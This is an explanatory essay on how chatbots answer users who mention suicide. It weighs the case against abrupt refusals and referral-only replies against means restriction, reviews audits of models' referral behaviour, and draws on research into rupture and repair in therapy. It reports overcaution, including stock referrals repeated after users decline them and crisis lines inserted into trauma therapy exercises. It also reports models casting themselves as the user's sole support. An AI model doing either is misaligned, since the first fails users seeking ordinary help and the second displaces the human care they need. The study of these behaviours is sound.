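# When chatbots refuse suicidal users: broken trust, lost disclosure and the risk of worse sources

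## The argument against refusing, and the terms it depends on

If you are thinking about suicide, you can call or text 988 in the US and Canada, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or call Lifeline on 13 11 14 in Australia. Elsewhere, you can find a helpline through Befrienders Worldwide.

General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer typed messages on almost any subject. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce fluent replies from large amounts of text. Companies do not market them as health products, but people use them that way. NPR's August 2026 story *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* reports that 3 in 10 adults in one survey use digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Some of these people tell a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide, and many chatbots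 reply that they cannot help, give the number of a crisis line, or do both. Some users and clinicians object that this feels like rejection, silences the person and sends some people to more dangerous sources. Others answer that it protects people during a short, dangerous state. People in this dispute often fail to distinguish between a chatbot declining to tell someone how to end their life and a chatbot withdrawing from that person.

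The usual figure for the scale of the problem comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". NPR applied that share to ChatGPT's reported 900 million users, which gives 1.35 million people a week. This figure is rough because it combines a rate from October 2025 with a user count that NPR itself hedges, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Because such conversations are rare, OpenAI also accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, much as a good test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. Some of the 1.35 million were therefore probably not suicidal,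 and the detection will have missed others who were. OpenAI did not report how many of these users met a refusal, which is the figure most needed to support the argument against refusing.

### What people ask, and how one reply lands

People write to chatbots about suicide for different reasons. Some disclose suicidal thoughts, plans or intent. Others ask a general question, such as one about warning signs or statistics. Others ask for lethal-means information, which would help a person choose or carry out a way of ending their life. A chatbot could give all of them the same answer: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that. If you are struggling, please contact a crisis line."

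A woman writes to a chatbot at two in the morning that she has been thinking about ending her life since her divorce and has told nobody. She has not requested anything the chatbot could decline, so the word "that" in its refusal can only refer to what she has just confided. The refusal also ends the conversation seconds after she began it.

A student worried about his flatmate asks a chatbot whether raising the subject of suicide with a friend could make things worse. The stock answer offers him a crisis line, though he is not in crisis himself, and withholds information that might help him look after his flatmate. Prevention programmes teach lay people to do what he is considering. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes one such method, Question, Persuade and Refer, in which volunteers learn to ask a person directly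 about thoughts of self-harm, persuade them to seek care and direct them to it.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has decided to die and asks it how. The stock answer begins by withholding information that could kill him, but its only response to his decision is to suggest that he call someone else.

Real messages are harder to sort than these. The man disclosed and asked in the same message, and a question that looks like homework can come from a person at risk. In a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic sorts its test messages by how clear the danger is: clearly concerning requests, benign ones such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. That is a sensible way to test a safeguard, but judging a refusal also requires knowing what the user wanted from the reply, because that is what the chatbot is refusing.

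### Refusals and referrals

A chatbot refuses when it declines to do what the user asked, either openly or by changing the subject. In a hard refusal, it says plainly that it cannot help with something or discuss it. In a soft refusal, it keeps talking but steers away from the request, for example by offering sympathy and a breathing exercise instead of answering a question. A referral is any recommendation to contact a person or service outside the chat, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a friend. A long and attentive reply can include a referral. A referral-only reply is a stock message that gives the referral and does not otherwise engage with what the user said.

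Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) use a wider definition of refusal in *Beyond the Single Turn*, for which they surveyed 53 users and mental health professionals in the United States and interviewed 16 of them. They count as a refusal any reply that fails, explicitly or implicitly, to engage with a request in the way the user expects in that context. The woman at two in the morning made no request, so a reply giving only a crisis number is a referral-only reply under the narrower definition, but a refusal under the wider one because she expected somebody to answer her. The wider definition fits her experience better, but it makes refusals much harder to count, since identical words can be a refusal to one user and a reasonable answer to another.

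Companies shape these replies first through written policies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and to minimise harm. These aims conflict when a user asks for information about lethal means. Under Anthropic's protocol on suicidal ideation, Claude should respond with empathy, refer the user to trained people and remain supportive. Companies then train their models to follow these policies. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for replies its makers consider appropriate. Anthropic bases those judgements partly on human feedback and partly on data it generates from its own idea of Claude's character. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal answers and rate the model's, but the raters agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Separate programs also monitor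 the conversation. Anthropic uses a classifier, a small model that scans messages for signs of risk, to display a banner with helpline details. OpenAI's classifiers block replies that go against the safety training, according to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In September 2025 OpenAI also began testing a system that can switch a sensitive conversation to a different model mid-chat, one message at a time, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

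A sudden change of tone may therefore have nothing to do with the model's training. Unlike a banner, a blocked reply stops the conversation. If another program replaces the model's reply with its own message, training the model to refuse more gently will not soften that message.

### The argument in six steps

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) make the main psychological argument against refusing. They coin the term "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm" for what happens to a person when a chatbot breaks off an emotionally charged conversation for safety reasons. They compare this to a therapist abandoning a client by ending treatment suddenly and without a transition, and they expect a distressed chatbot user to feel similarly rejected and ashamed, and to be less willing to seek help again. The article is a viewpoint, and its main illustration is one anonymous post on the social platform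 RedNote, by a user who had felt complete empathy from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted. Critics of refusal often also worry that the person will look elsewhere.

1. Chatbots often answer talk of suicide with a refusal or a referral-only reply.
2. Users experience such a reply as a rupture, a breakdown in what had felt like a trusting relationship.
3. A rupture ends disclosure.
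4. Some users then go to another source because of the refusal, when they would otherwise have stayed (displacement).
5. What they find there is worse. It may be a pro-suicide forum, an online community that tolerates or encourages suicide and shares lethal-means information, or an unrestricted model, a language model without working safety training.
6. So refusing does more harm than engaging.

Audits of chatbot replies can settle Premise 1 by counting, product by product. Saltz and Leibowicz quote McBain and colleagues, who described "hard stops" followed by a crisis number as a common safeguard in 2025. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, most large companies agreed by early 2026 on offering crisis resources but differed in how much else their chatbots would say. "Rupture" in Premise 2 is a clinical term, and it is an open question whether a bond with software can rupture in that sense.

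Premise 3 leaves unclear whether users stop confiding only in the chatbot or in everyone. A user who tells a sister instead has lost nothing. The argument works only if users commonly conclude that nobody wants to hear it, in which case they may have lost a great deal.

Premise 4 is difficult to test because it is a claim about what would have happened without the refusal. Somebody who visits a forum after a refusal might have gone there anyway. Premise 4 can also be true while premise 5 is false. After getting refusals from ChatGPT, one user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed moved to Gemini, another mainstream chatbot with its own safeguards, rather than to a pro-suicide forum.

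Each step in the chain applies to fewer people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the people who disclose meet a refusal, half of those feel a rupture, half of those stop disclosing and half of those go elsewhere. One in sixteen would then reach the other source. That is still about 84,000 of 1.35 million people a week, so a small share would be no reason to dismiss the worry. But the same reasoning applies to the users a wrong answer would endanger, even if they are a small share, and none of the five premises accounts for them. To reach the conclusion, a critic of refusal has to weigh the people a refusal hurts against the people it protects.

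### The argument for refusing

Defenders of refusal argue that a suicidal crisis may pass, so anything that delays access to a lethal method is worth having. This is the idea behind means restriction, which is preventing suicide by making lethal means harder to reach. Saltz and Leibowicz note that a person can move towards crisis and back towards stability within a single conversation, and that nobody can predict with any certainty who will make an attempt. A chatbot also cannot see the person or check what they tell it. If its answer helps someone die, the harm is irreversible, whereas somebody can still reach a person who feels rebuffed. On this view, a chatbot should withhold information about lethal methods and refer the person to other people for help. The clinicians in the study by Tang and colleagues generally supported referral on similar grounds. One of them reasoned that nobody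 knows how a user will interpret a chatbot's words, and so "the best thing is just to defer in that moment".

There is also a case against long supportive conversations themselves. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges, so ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. A supportive chatbot may also take the place of people who could do more. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29, had instructed ChatGPT to act as her therapist and had told it about her suicidal thoughts. Her parents, best friend and actual therapist did not know how serious things were. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot more of Sophie's distress would have come out in her relationships with people, and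 that she might be alive.

Rottenberg's case is difficult for the argument against refusing, though a single case cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and Reiley does not claim to know. When Rottenberg disclosed her suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT acknowledged them, suggested professional help and a safety plan, and gave the 988 number. That response is much closer to what critics of refusal ask for than a hard stop. She kept confiding in the chatbot, but this did not lead her to tell anyone else.

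### Keep talking, or give the information

The conclusion that refusing does more harm than engaging is unclear about what "engaging" means. It could mean that the chatbot should keep talking, asking questions and responding to what the person said, with or without a referral. Or it could mean that the chatbot should give the information the person asked for, including information about lethal means.

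The case for "keep talking" needs premises 1 to 3 and some evidence that people do better when the chatbot replies more fully than when it stops. Displacement would strengthen the case but is not essential to it. People who hold this view can still oppose sharing any information about lethal means. Ni and Yang accept that refusal is necessary for safety but object to how chatbots do it. They propose that the chatbot acknowledge the person's distress, explain its limits in plain language, offer a choice of next steps and help plan them. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that cutting off a conversation during a crisis may itself be a harm, and point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. The companies' stated policies are much the same. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to "shift into supportive, empathic language".

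The case for giving the information is much harder to make, and it depends almost entirely on premises 4 and 5. Its defender would have to show that people refused by a chatbot find lethal-means information elsewhere, that they come to more harm using it than they would have using the chatbot's answer, and that this extra harm outweighs the deaths that answering would cause among people who would have stopped looking after the first refusal. Testimony that a refusal felt cruel, however sincere and common, is not evidence for any of these claims. Neither Ni and Yang nor Saltz and Leibowicz argue for giving the information.

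The woman at two in the morning asked for no information, so engaging with her means only continuing to talk. The chatbot can answer the student's question. The difference between talking and giving information matters with the man who has decided to die. The chatbot can decline to tell him how and still ask him what has happened.

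## What chatbots now do when a user mentions suicide

Premise 1 is that chatbots often answer talk of suicide with a refusal or only a referral. Two years ago, that was a fair description of how some chatbots handled questions about suicide. It is mostly false of today's models when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, though a few come close to responding this way.

### Three chatbots in 2024

McBain and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked 13 clinical experts to sort them into five levels of risk, from very low to very high. According to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*, a request for advice about a friend with suicidal thoughts counted as low risk, and some questions about lethality as high risk. The researchers asked three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude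 3.5 Sonnet, each question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies. They called a reply direct if it answered the question and indirect if it declined to answer or pointed to a hotline.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered a very high-risk question, and their handling of very low-risk questions also matched the experts' ratings. But ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the odds of a direct answer did not differ significantly between very low-risk questions and those at low, medium or high risk, so the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between risk levels below very high.

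Gemini was much less likely than ChatGPT or Claude to answer directly. Its odds of doing so were about one-eleventh of ChatGPT's (odds ratio 0.09), while Claude's were twice ChatGPT's. Since no chatbot answered a very high-risk question, Gemini's extra caution applied only to less dangerous questions, probably including low-risk ones. The student who wants to know how to talk to his flatmate would have been much less likely to get an answer from Gemini than from ChatGPT.

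These results are out of date, because the companies have since replaced the three models. The study's design also limits what it can show about refusal. The researchers asked each question on its own, with no surrounding conversation, and an indirect reply could be anything from a hard refusal to a kind message that included a helpline. They measured how often chatbots withheld an answer, and it took a different kind of test to find out how a chatbot treats someone who confides in it.

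### What happens when the user declines a referral

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, run in September 2026. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians had adapted from the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard tool for assessing suicide risk. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active thoughts of suicide, and five an intent to act. When a chatbot first recommended a person or service outside the chat, the scripted user declined, beginning with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user declined again only if the next reply still contained a referral, up to ten times. The researchers defined a chatbot's persistence as the number of declined referrals after which it still recommended outside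 help. Finally, the user asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history, regardless of the replies, to test whether the chatbot would bring up help again unprompted.

Every conversation contained a referral at some point, and 99.7% had one in the chatbot's first reply, nearly always naming a specific service. The first reply also asked about the user's safety in 72.6% of conversations. Nepal and colleagues did not report how many of the other first replies engaged with the user in some other way, so the share that only gave a referral could be anywhere from zero to about 27%.

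According to Nepal and colleagues, California's SB 243 has required companion chatbots since January 2026 to refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services. A reply containing only a referral would meet this requirement as well as an attentive one would. Nepal and colleagues also note that neither current laws nor current evaluation frameworks specify what a chatbot should do if the user declines the referral.

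The chatbots differed in how long they kept suggesting outside help after the user declined it. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest mean persistence, at 9.94 declined referrals, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, at 0.01. Eight of the chatbots stopped suggesting outside help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot still made a referral after the tenth refusal. The table gives results for nine of the chatbots. Its first and last columns are percentages of conversations, and the middle two are percentages of each chatbot's replies while the user was declining help.

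| Chatbot | Still referring after ten declined referrals | Offered to continue | Asked about safety | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 26.3% | 11.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.3% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 96.8% | 97.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
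| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 82.5% | 50.3% | 4.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 97.3% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

Most current models refer the user and keep talking. For all but three chatbots, between 82.5% and 100% of replies offered to continue the conversation. This group includes the model that serves free users of ChatGPT, which is only one row in the table but matters more because so many people use it. The other three, the two Gemini Flash models and Grok 4.7, repeated the referral and seldom offered to go on. No two of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 1,491 replies at this stage were identical, so it was not printing a stock message. But a person who asked it to keep talking got a newly worded recommendation to talk to someone else, up to ten times in a row, which is close to what critics of refusal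 describe.

A chatbot can stop referring a user to outside help and still attend to the danger. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 responded to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts with crisis numbers for two countries. When the user declined, it answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked about the user's safety, but gave no further referral. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the referral as soon as the user declined, yet raised outside help again in 76% of conversations after the user had changed the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.3%. A score based only on referrals would rank Gemini 3.7 Flash first, because it almost never stopped referring, but it asked about safety in only 2% of its replies while the user was declining and in 0.7% after the change of subject.

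Only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2.0%) asked what was keeping the user from seeking it, although programmes that train lay people in suicide prevention teach them to work through such barriers. Chatbots were modestly more persistent when the user expressed intent than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead, continuing through 1.26 more declined referrals after adjustment for differences between chatbots. The difference was much larger after the change of subject, when chatbots returned to the referral in 68.4% of conversations that had opened with intent and 40.0% of those that had opened with a passive wish.

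The researchers compared two consecutive versions of five models, and in all five pairs the newer version stopped referring sooner. Mean persistence in referring fell by about half in both OpenAI lines. It was already near zero in both Claude lines, and in Gemini Flash it fell only slightly from near the maximum. Offers to continue talking hardly changed, appearing in 96.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies and 97.7% of GPT-6 Sol's. These results do not support the concern that chatbots are becoming quicker to turn people away.

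It is unclear whether that is an improvement. Nepal and colleagues think it is hard to justify dropping the subject after a user declines one referral, but they also say that nobody has tested which kind of continued engagement best leads people to help. They found that the chatbots that stopped referring soonest more often presented themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). If that is right, some models are moving towards the opposite fault from refusal, taking the place of the people they should refer users to. However, this was the study's least reliable measure. The language model that coded the replies found such self-presentation in 35.0% of a sample of 200, while Claude Opus 5, given the same instructions, found it in 14.5% of those it coded legibly. The two models' rankings of the chatbots were only roughly similar.

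Several features of the test make chatbots look more willing to talk than they might be in real use. The scripted user's first line after a referral is a request to keep talking, so an offer to continue is the obvious reply. The coding counted even "I'm here" as an offer, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot engaged with what the person had said. The script also gave the chatbot little to engage with, because the user had no age, history or circumstances and declined in the same words every time. All the conversations were in English.

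The researchers also tested the models through a programming interface with no system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company can add to its app. Apps may have other safeguards, such as the banners, blocked replies and mid-chat switches between models that Anthropic and OpenAI have described, so someone using an app could meet a hard stop that never occurs on the bare model. Nepal and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence against premise 1 for the models, but weaker evidence against it for the apps. Their results are not evidence of how reliably chatbots withhold information about lethal means, because the user in their tests never asked for it and they did not screen the replies for it.

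### One model that stopped inviting the user to go on

The results of an earlier test of a single model were much closer to what premise 1 describes. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) recruited 43 practising therapists and trainees in the United States to play five fictional clients. Each client made seven statements, each disclosing one more risk factor, such as hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression or a past suicide attempt. The participants reworded the statements, sent them to OLMo-2-32b, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and recorded what each reply contained. They reviewed 829 replies in July 2025.

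The model's replies were kind but distant. They nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support, but only 41% named a specific resource and just 14% invited the user to say more about the problem. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a disclosure of past self-injury without suicidal intent, the researchers estimated that the probability of an invitation was 0.8% on the seventh turn, only 16% as high as on the first. The model also became more likely to acknowledge the risk over those turns. A user who had already made six disclosures would therefore typically get a reply to the seventh that acknowledged the risk, expressed empathy and suggested seeking support elsewhere, but did not invite the user to say more.

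Judd and colleagues call this "withdrawal" and consider it a hazard because users may read it as stigma. Their design cannot show that the disclosures caused it, because every turn added exactly one risk factor, so risk rose with conversation length. A model that invites less as conversations get longer would have produced the same curve. They also tested only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors. OLMo-2-32b matches GPT-4o mini on academic benchmarks, so it is closer in generation to McBain's models than to Nepal's.

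The gap between its 14% and the 82.5% or more that Nepal and colleagues found in most chatbots is partly due to different definitions. The therapists looked for openness to further talk about the high-risk concern itself, and "I'm here" might not qualify. Some of the newer chatbots might score lower on this stricter test. But definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because most of those chatbots also asked about the user's safety in more than 80% of their replies.

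### Too few referrals, and too many

Critics of refusal complain that chatbots send people away, but other researchers complain that chatbots fail to refer people to help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published by TIME, reports on research by the company Scale AI, which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently do not refer users to resources. According to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, 19 licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 dialogues simulating a person in crisis, and the company tested 25 models on them. In about 35% of the dialogues, the models recognised the distress but offered no useful resources, often replying with sympathy alone. Results were worse in long conversations.

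The apparent conflict between a referral rate of 99.7% and a failure rate of 35%, reported within a week of each other, is probably due largely to which reply the researchers scored. Claude Opus 5.5 referred the user in almost every first reply that Nepal and colleagues collected, but in almost none of the second replies, which came after the user had declined. If they had scored only the second replies, they would have concluded that the model hardly ever refers anyone. A clinician writing a realistic crisis dialogue may well include a person who has already turned down help, or who reveals the danger late.

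Chatbots also tend to respond worse when a user hints at suicide than when the user mentions it outright. The statements in the September audit were explicit. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test of six models by the company Mpathic, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up slowly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, sent five models 2,046 single messages drawn from public mental health datasets. Several of the models responded well to explicit disclosures, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic replies.

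The two effects may together explain why findings on Chinese models differ. The non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*, found that Chinese models rarely redirected users to human support, while chatbots like ChatGPT did so consistently in obvious crises. All four Chinese models in the September audit gave a referral when the user first disclosed suicidal thoughts. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, for one, soon stopped giving referrals and almost never resumed, which could easily count as rarely redirecting users when the whole conversation is assessed.

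The evidence for too much redirection comes from a very different setting, therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) had four models play the therapist in 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment in which the patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress. The therapist's job is to keep the account going, so calming the patient down at that point defeats the purpose. Three AI judges scored the replies, and in 274 flagged cases a model had inserted crisis lines or emergency services into the exercise. Of these, 139 came from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 83 from Qwen 3.5 122B, 50 from OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B and 2 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one scenario, the patient was remembering a past hostage situation, and Gemini instructed them to obey the authorities on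 the scene.

The same weakness could produce both errors. A model that responds mainly to alarming words will call for help when a patient who is now safe describes an old fear, and will miss a person who uses mild language to hide a present one. This is conjecture, but it fits the results better than the idea that companies have simply made their models too cautious or too lax.

The paper's title goes further than its experiment can support. BN and colleagues blame safety training, but they compared four finished models rather than the same model with and without that training. Only six of the 250 scenarios involved imminent risk, and for these the paper gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for therapeutic appropriateness as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another. No human clinician checked the judges' scores. The judges' average scores for appropriateness also differed widely, at 0.90 from GPT-5.4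 and 0.52 from Claude Opus 4.6, apparently because GPT-5.4 treated the exchanges as ordinary supportive conversation and Opus treated them as therapy. Judges could therefore disagree about whether a given reply should include a crisis line.

Researchers also hold models to incompatible standards. In a second experiment, BN and colleagues took 29 everyday exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, on matters such as housework and sleep, and added a remark expressing distress, for example that the client had been having thoughts of hurting themselves. They had told the models not to bring up crisis resources unless the danger was imminent. Gemini and Qwen, which had inserted the most crisis lines into the trauma exercises, completed these exercises without any safety messages that the judges flagged, which the paper counts as robust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often acknowledged the remark, did the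 exercise and then checked on the client's safety. The judges flagged a safety insertion in 31% of its replies, which the paper counts as interference. In an ordinary conversation, most people would want the check. An auditor looking for missed referrals would have preferred Claude's replies and faulted Gemini and Qwen for completing the exercise without a safety message after a mention of self-harm.

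## What rupture means in therapy, and whether it applies to a chatbot

Premise 2 is that users experience a refusal or a referral-only reply as a rupture. Psychotherapy researchers have studied ruptures for about 30 years, and some of their findings apply to chatbots. But the term assumes a certain kind of relationship, and what people have with a chatbot is only partly like it.

### The alliance, and what counts as a rupture

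Bordin (1979), in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, divided the working alliance between therapist and patient into three parts: agreement on goals, agreement on the tasks they will do to reach those goals, and a bond. He argued that the strength of this alliance would turn out to be the major factor in whether patients change.

A rupture is trouble in any of the three parts of the alliance. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) gives an example of each. The patient and therapist may disagree about the goal, as when the patient wants quick relief from panic attacks and the therapist wants insight. They may disagree about the task, as when the patient wants to go over his history and the therapist prefers to work on present problems. Or the patient may feel patronised or misunderstood, which strains the bond. Ruptures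 range from a tension that one person barely notices to a complete breakdown, and most are less dramatic than the word suggests.

Ruptures are common, and people often disagree about when one has happened. In one study that Safran and colleagues review, therapists reported ruptures in 43% of sessions and patients in only 19%. In another, which followed five patients through 151 sessions, patients reported ruptures in 42% of sessions, while judges who read the transcripts found signs of rupture in 77%. The judges' findings were not significantly associated with the patients' reports. Researchers who search chat logs for ruptures may therefore find something different from what users felt.

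People in a rupture tend to move away from the other person or against them, which Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag (2022), in *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World*, call withdrawal and confrontation. A patient who withdraws goes silent, changes the subject, talks in abstractions or grudgingly goes along with something to avoid a conflict. A patient who confronts criticises the therapist or tries to take control. People who withdraw preserve the relationship by giving up what they want, and people who confront do the reverse. A user who answers a crisis message with "ok, thanks" and never raises the subject again may have withdrawn, but the log would show only a polite ending. A user who types "you're just covering yourself" has confronted the chatbot and given it a complaint to respond to.

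Therapists withdraw and confront too. A chatbot reply that only offers a referral looks much like a therapist's withdrawal, because in both cases someone has said something painful and the response moves away from it.

### How therapists repair a rupture

Repair begins when the therapist or the patient acknowledges, openly or tacitly, that something has gone wrong. It ends when the patient has a new experience of the relationship, such as objecting to something and being taken seriously. Muran and colleagues describe three ways of getting there, and therapists often combine them.

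The quickest way to repair a rupture is to clear up a misunderstanding or validate a feeling, often in just two turns of conversation. The therapist explains what she meant, or says that it makes sense for the patient to be annoyed with her. She can also renegotiate the work. If a patient dreads an exercise, she can quietly alter it, ask what is getting in the way and devise a different one with him, or explain better why it is worth doing. The slowest way is to explore the rupture itself. The therapist asks what is happening between them, a technique called metacommunication, and both consider their own part in it. A patient who has withdrawn works towards saying what he wants, while one who has been attacking the therapist works towards saying what hurt him.

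Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, used language models to play both counsellor and client. One of their dialogues shows the slow route step by step. The client, Marcus, likes films but fears being asked to leave the cinema for being there alone. The counsellor presses him for exact thoughts and bodily sensations until he says only that he doesn't know.

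1. The counsellor attends to the change, remarking that his answers have become shorter.
2. It explores what felt difficult. Marcus says he felt pushed for details after he had said that the scene was hard to picture.
3. It acknowledges its own contribution, which was to keep asking.
4. It renegotiates the task by asking what would be more comfortable. Marcus wants it to ask what he would like to talk about, and to let it be all right if he isn't sure.

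The counsellor then keeps the exercise but stops pressing for exact answers. Chai and colleagues designed it to do this by default because they think ruptures usually come from how counsellors do something rather than what they do. Critics of refusal who accept that chatbots should withhold lethal-means information take much the same view. The clients are simulated, so the dialogue illustrates the theory but is not evidence that repair works.

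Timing also matters. Attempts to change the patient, such as pointing out patterns in behaviour or thought, generally got lower ratings as responses during a rupture than as work for later sessions (Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried, 2018). A chatbot may make the same mistake when it offers a breathing exercise to someone who has just felt rebuffed.

Chatbots seem prone to ruptures. For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 short conversations between a user and a chatbot, each containing a rupture adapted from a manual for rating therapy sessions. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google identified the broad type of rupture every time, while 22 mental health experts matched the manual's label in 73% of their answers. This comparison makes the models look better than they are, because their prompts included the manual's definitions and they mostly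 matched phrases to them. When the models wrote the chatbot's next reply, the experts rated their attempts at repair 2.99 out of 5 on average. The experts most often complained that the replies acknowledged the problem and then hurried on to solutions. A few liked replies that set a limit without closing the conversation, and one praised a reply for telling the user what the chatbot could and could not do.

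### Repair and outcome

Safran and colleagues pooled three studies of 148 patients and found that repairing a rupture was associated with better therapy outcomes, with a correlation of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.39). A larger meta-analysis by Eubanks, Muran and Safran in 2018 covered 11 studies and 1,314 patients and found a correlation of 0.29 (0.10 to 0.47), according to *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* (2020). Squaring these correlations shows that repair is associated with about 6% to 8% of the variation in outcome.

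The evidence on ruptures themselves is thinner. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) found only four usable studies, with 301 clients in total, for *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*. More frequent or more intense ruptures were associated with worse outcomes (r = −0.21). Another 23 studies met the other criteria but did not report this association, so the estimate could easily change.

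These correlations do not establish that ruptures harm patients or that repair helps them. As Babl and colleagues point out, patients who are already doing badly may get into more difficulty with their therapists. A better test is whether patients improve more when their therapists are trained in repair, but the results are weak. Safran and colleagues found a small advantage over control groups (r = 0.15), which fell to 0.11 without one outlying study. The 2018 meta-analysis found no statistically significant effect of training on patients, according to *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* (2024). Much of this research also comes from the small group who developed the theory.

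The finding closest to the worry about chatbots comes from a study of patients with personality disorders, described by Safran and colleagues. Patients whose early ruptures went unresolved were more likely to leave treatment. An unrepaired rupture might matter more with a chatbot, because the user can leave with one click and has no appointment the following week at which to repair it, or it might matter less, because the user has less invested. The patients in these studies were all seeing human therapists, so we can't tell from the studies which is true.

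### Abrupt refusal secondary harm

Ni and Yang apply this theory to the harm a chatbot does by breaking off an emotional conversation for safety reasons, which they call abrupt refusal secondary harm. The harm is secondary because the safeguard causes it, much as a treatment can cause a side effect. They use the term only for harm caused by the way a chatbot delivers a refusal, not for general clumsiness or lack of empathy.

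In the sequence they propose, a user first confides in a chatbot, gets warm replies and comes to feel safe. Then something the user writes triggers a safeguard, and a stock message replaces the warm replies, often when the user most needs consistency. Without an explanation, the user may conclude that they have been rejected and feel confused, ashamed or abandoned. Afterwards, the user may trust the chatbot less or stop using it, and may become less willing to seek help from people.

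Ni and Yang use attachment theory to explain why the cut-off should hurt so much. The theory first described the bond between infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adult relationships, including therapy. A therapist who ends treatment without warning can revive an old insecurity about being left, particularly in patients with a history of rejection, trauma or depression. Ni and Yang suggest that a chatbot could do the same. If so, the harm should be greatest in people with such histories and in those who relied on the chatbot most. Researchers could test this. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, also think that patients differ in how prone they are to ruptures. They propose assessing this at the start of therapy and leaving repair work out of some treatments altogether, though their proposal is also untested.

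The article is a viewpoint with no new data. Ni and Yang describe the path as a heuristic for future research and say that researchers still need to separate the harm a refusal does from the vulnerability a user brings to it. Their main example cannot separate the two, because the anonymous RedNote user was already in severe distress when the warning appeared, and nobody knows how that person would have felt if the chatbot had continued. Ni and Yang also quote people from an earlier interview study who disliked such interruptions. Ni discloses that he founded Symbiotic Future AI, a Shanghai company that works on human–AI interaction.

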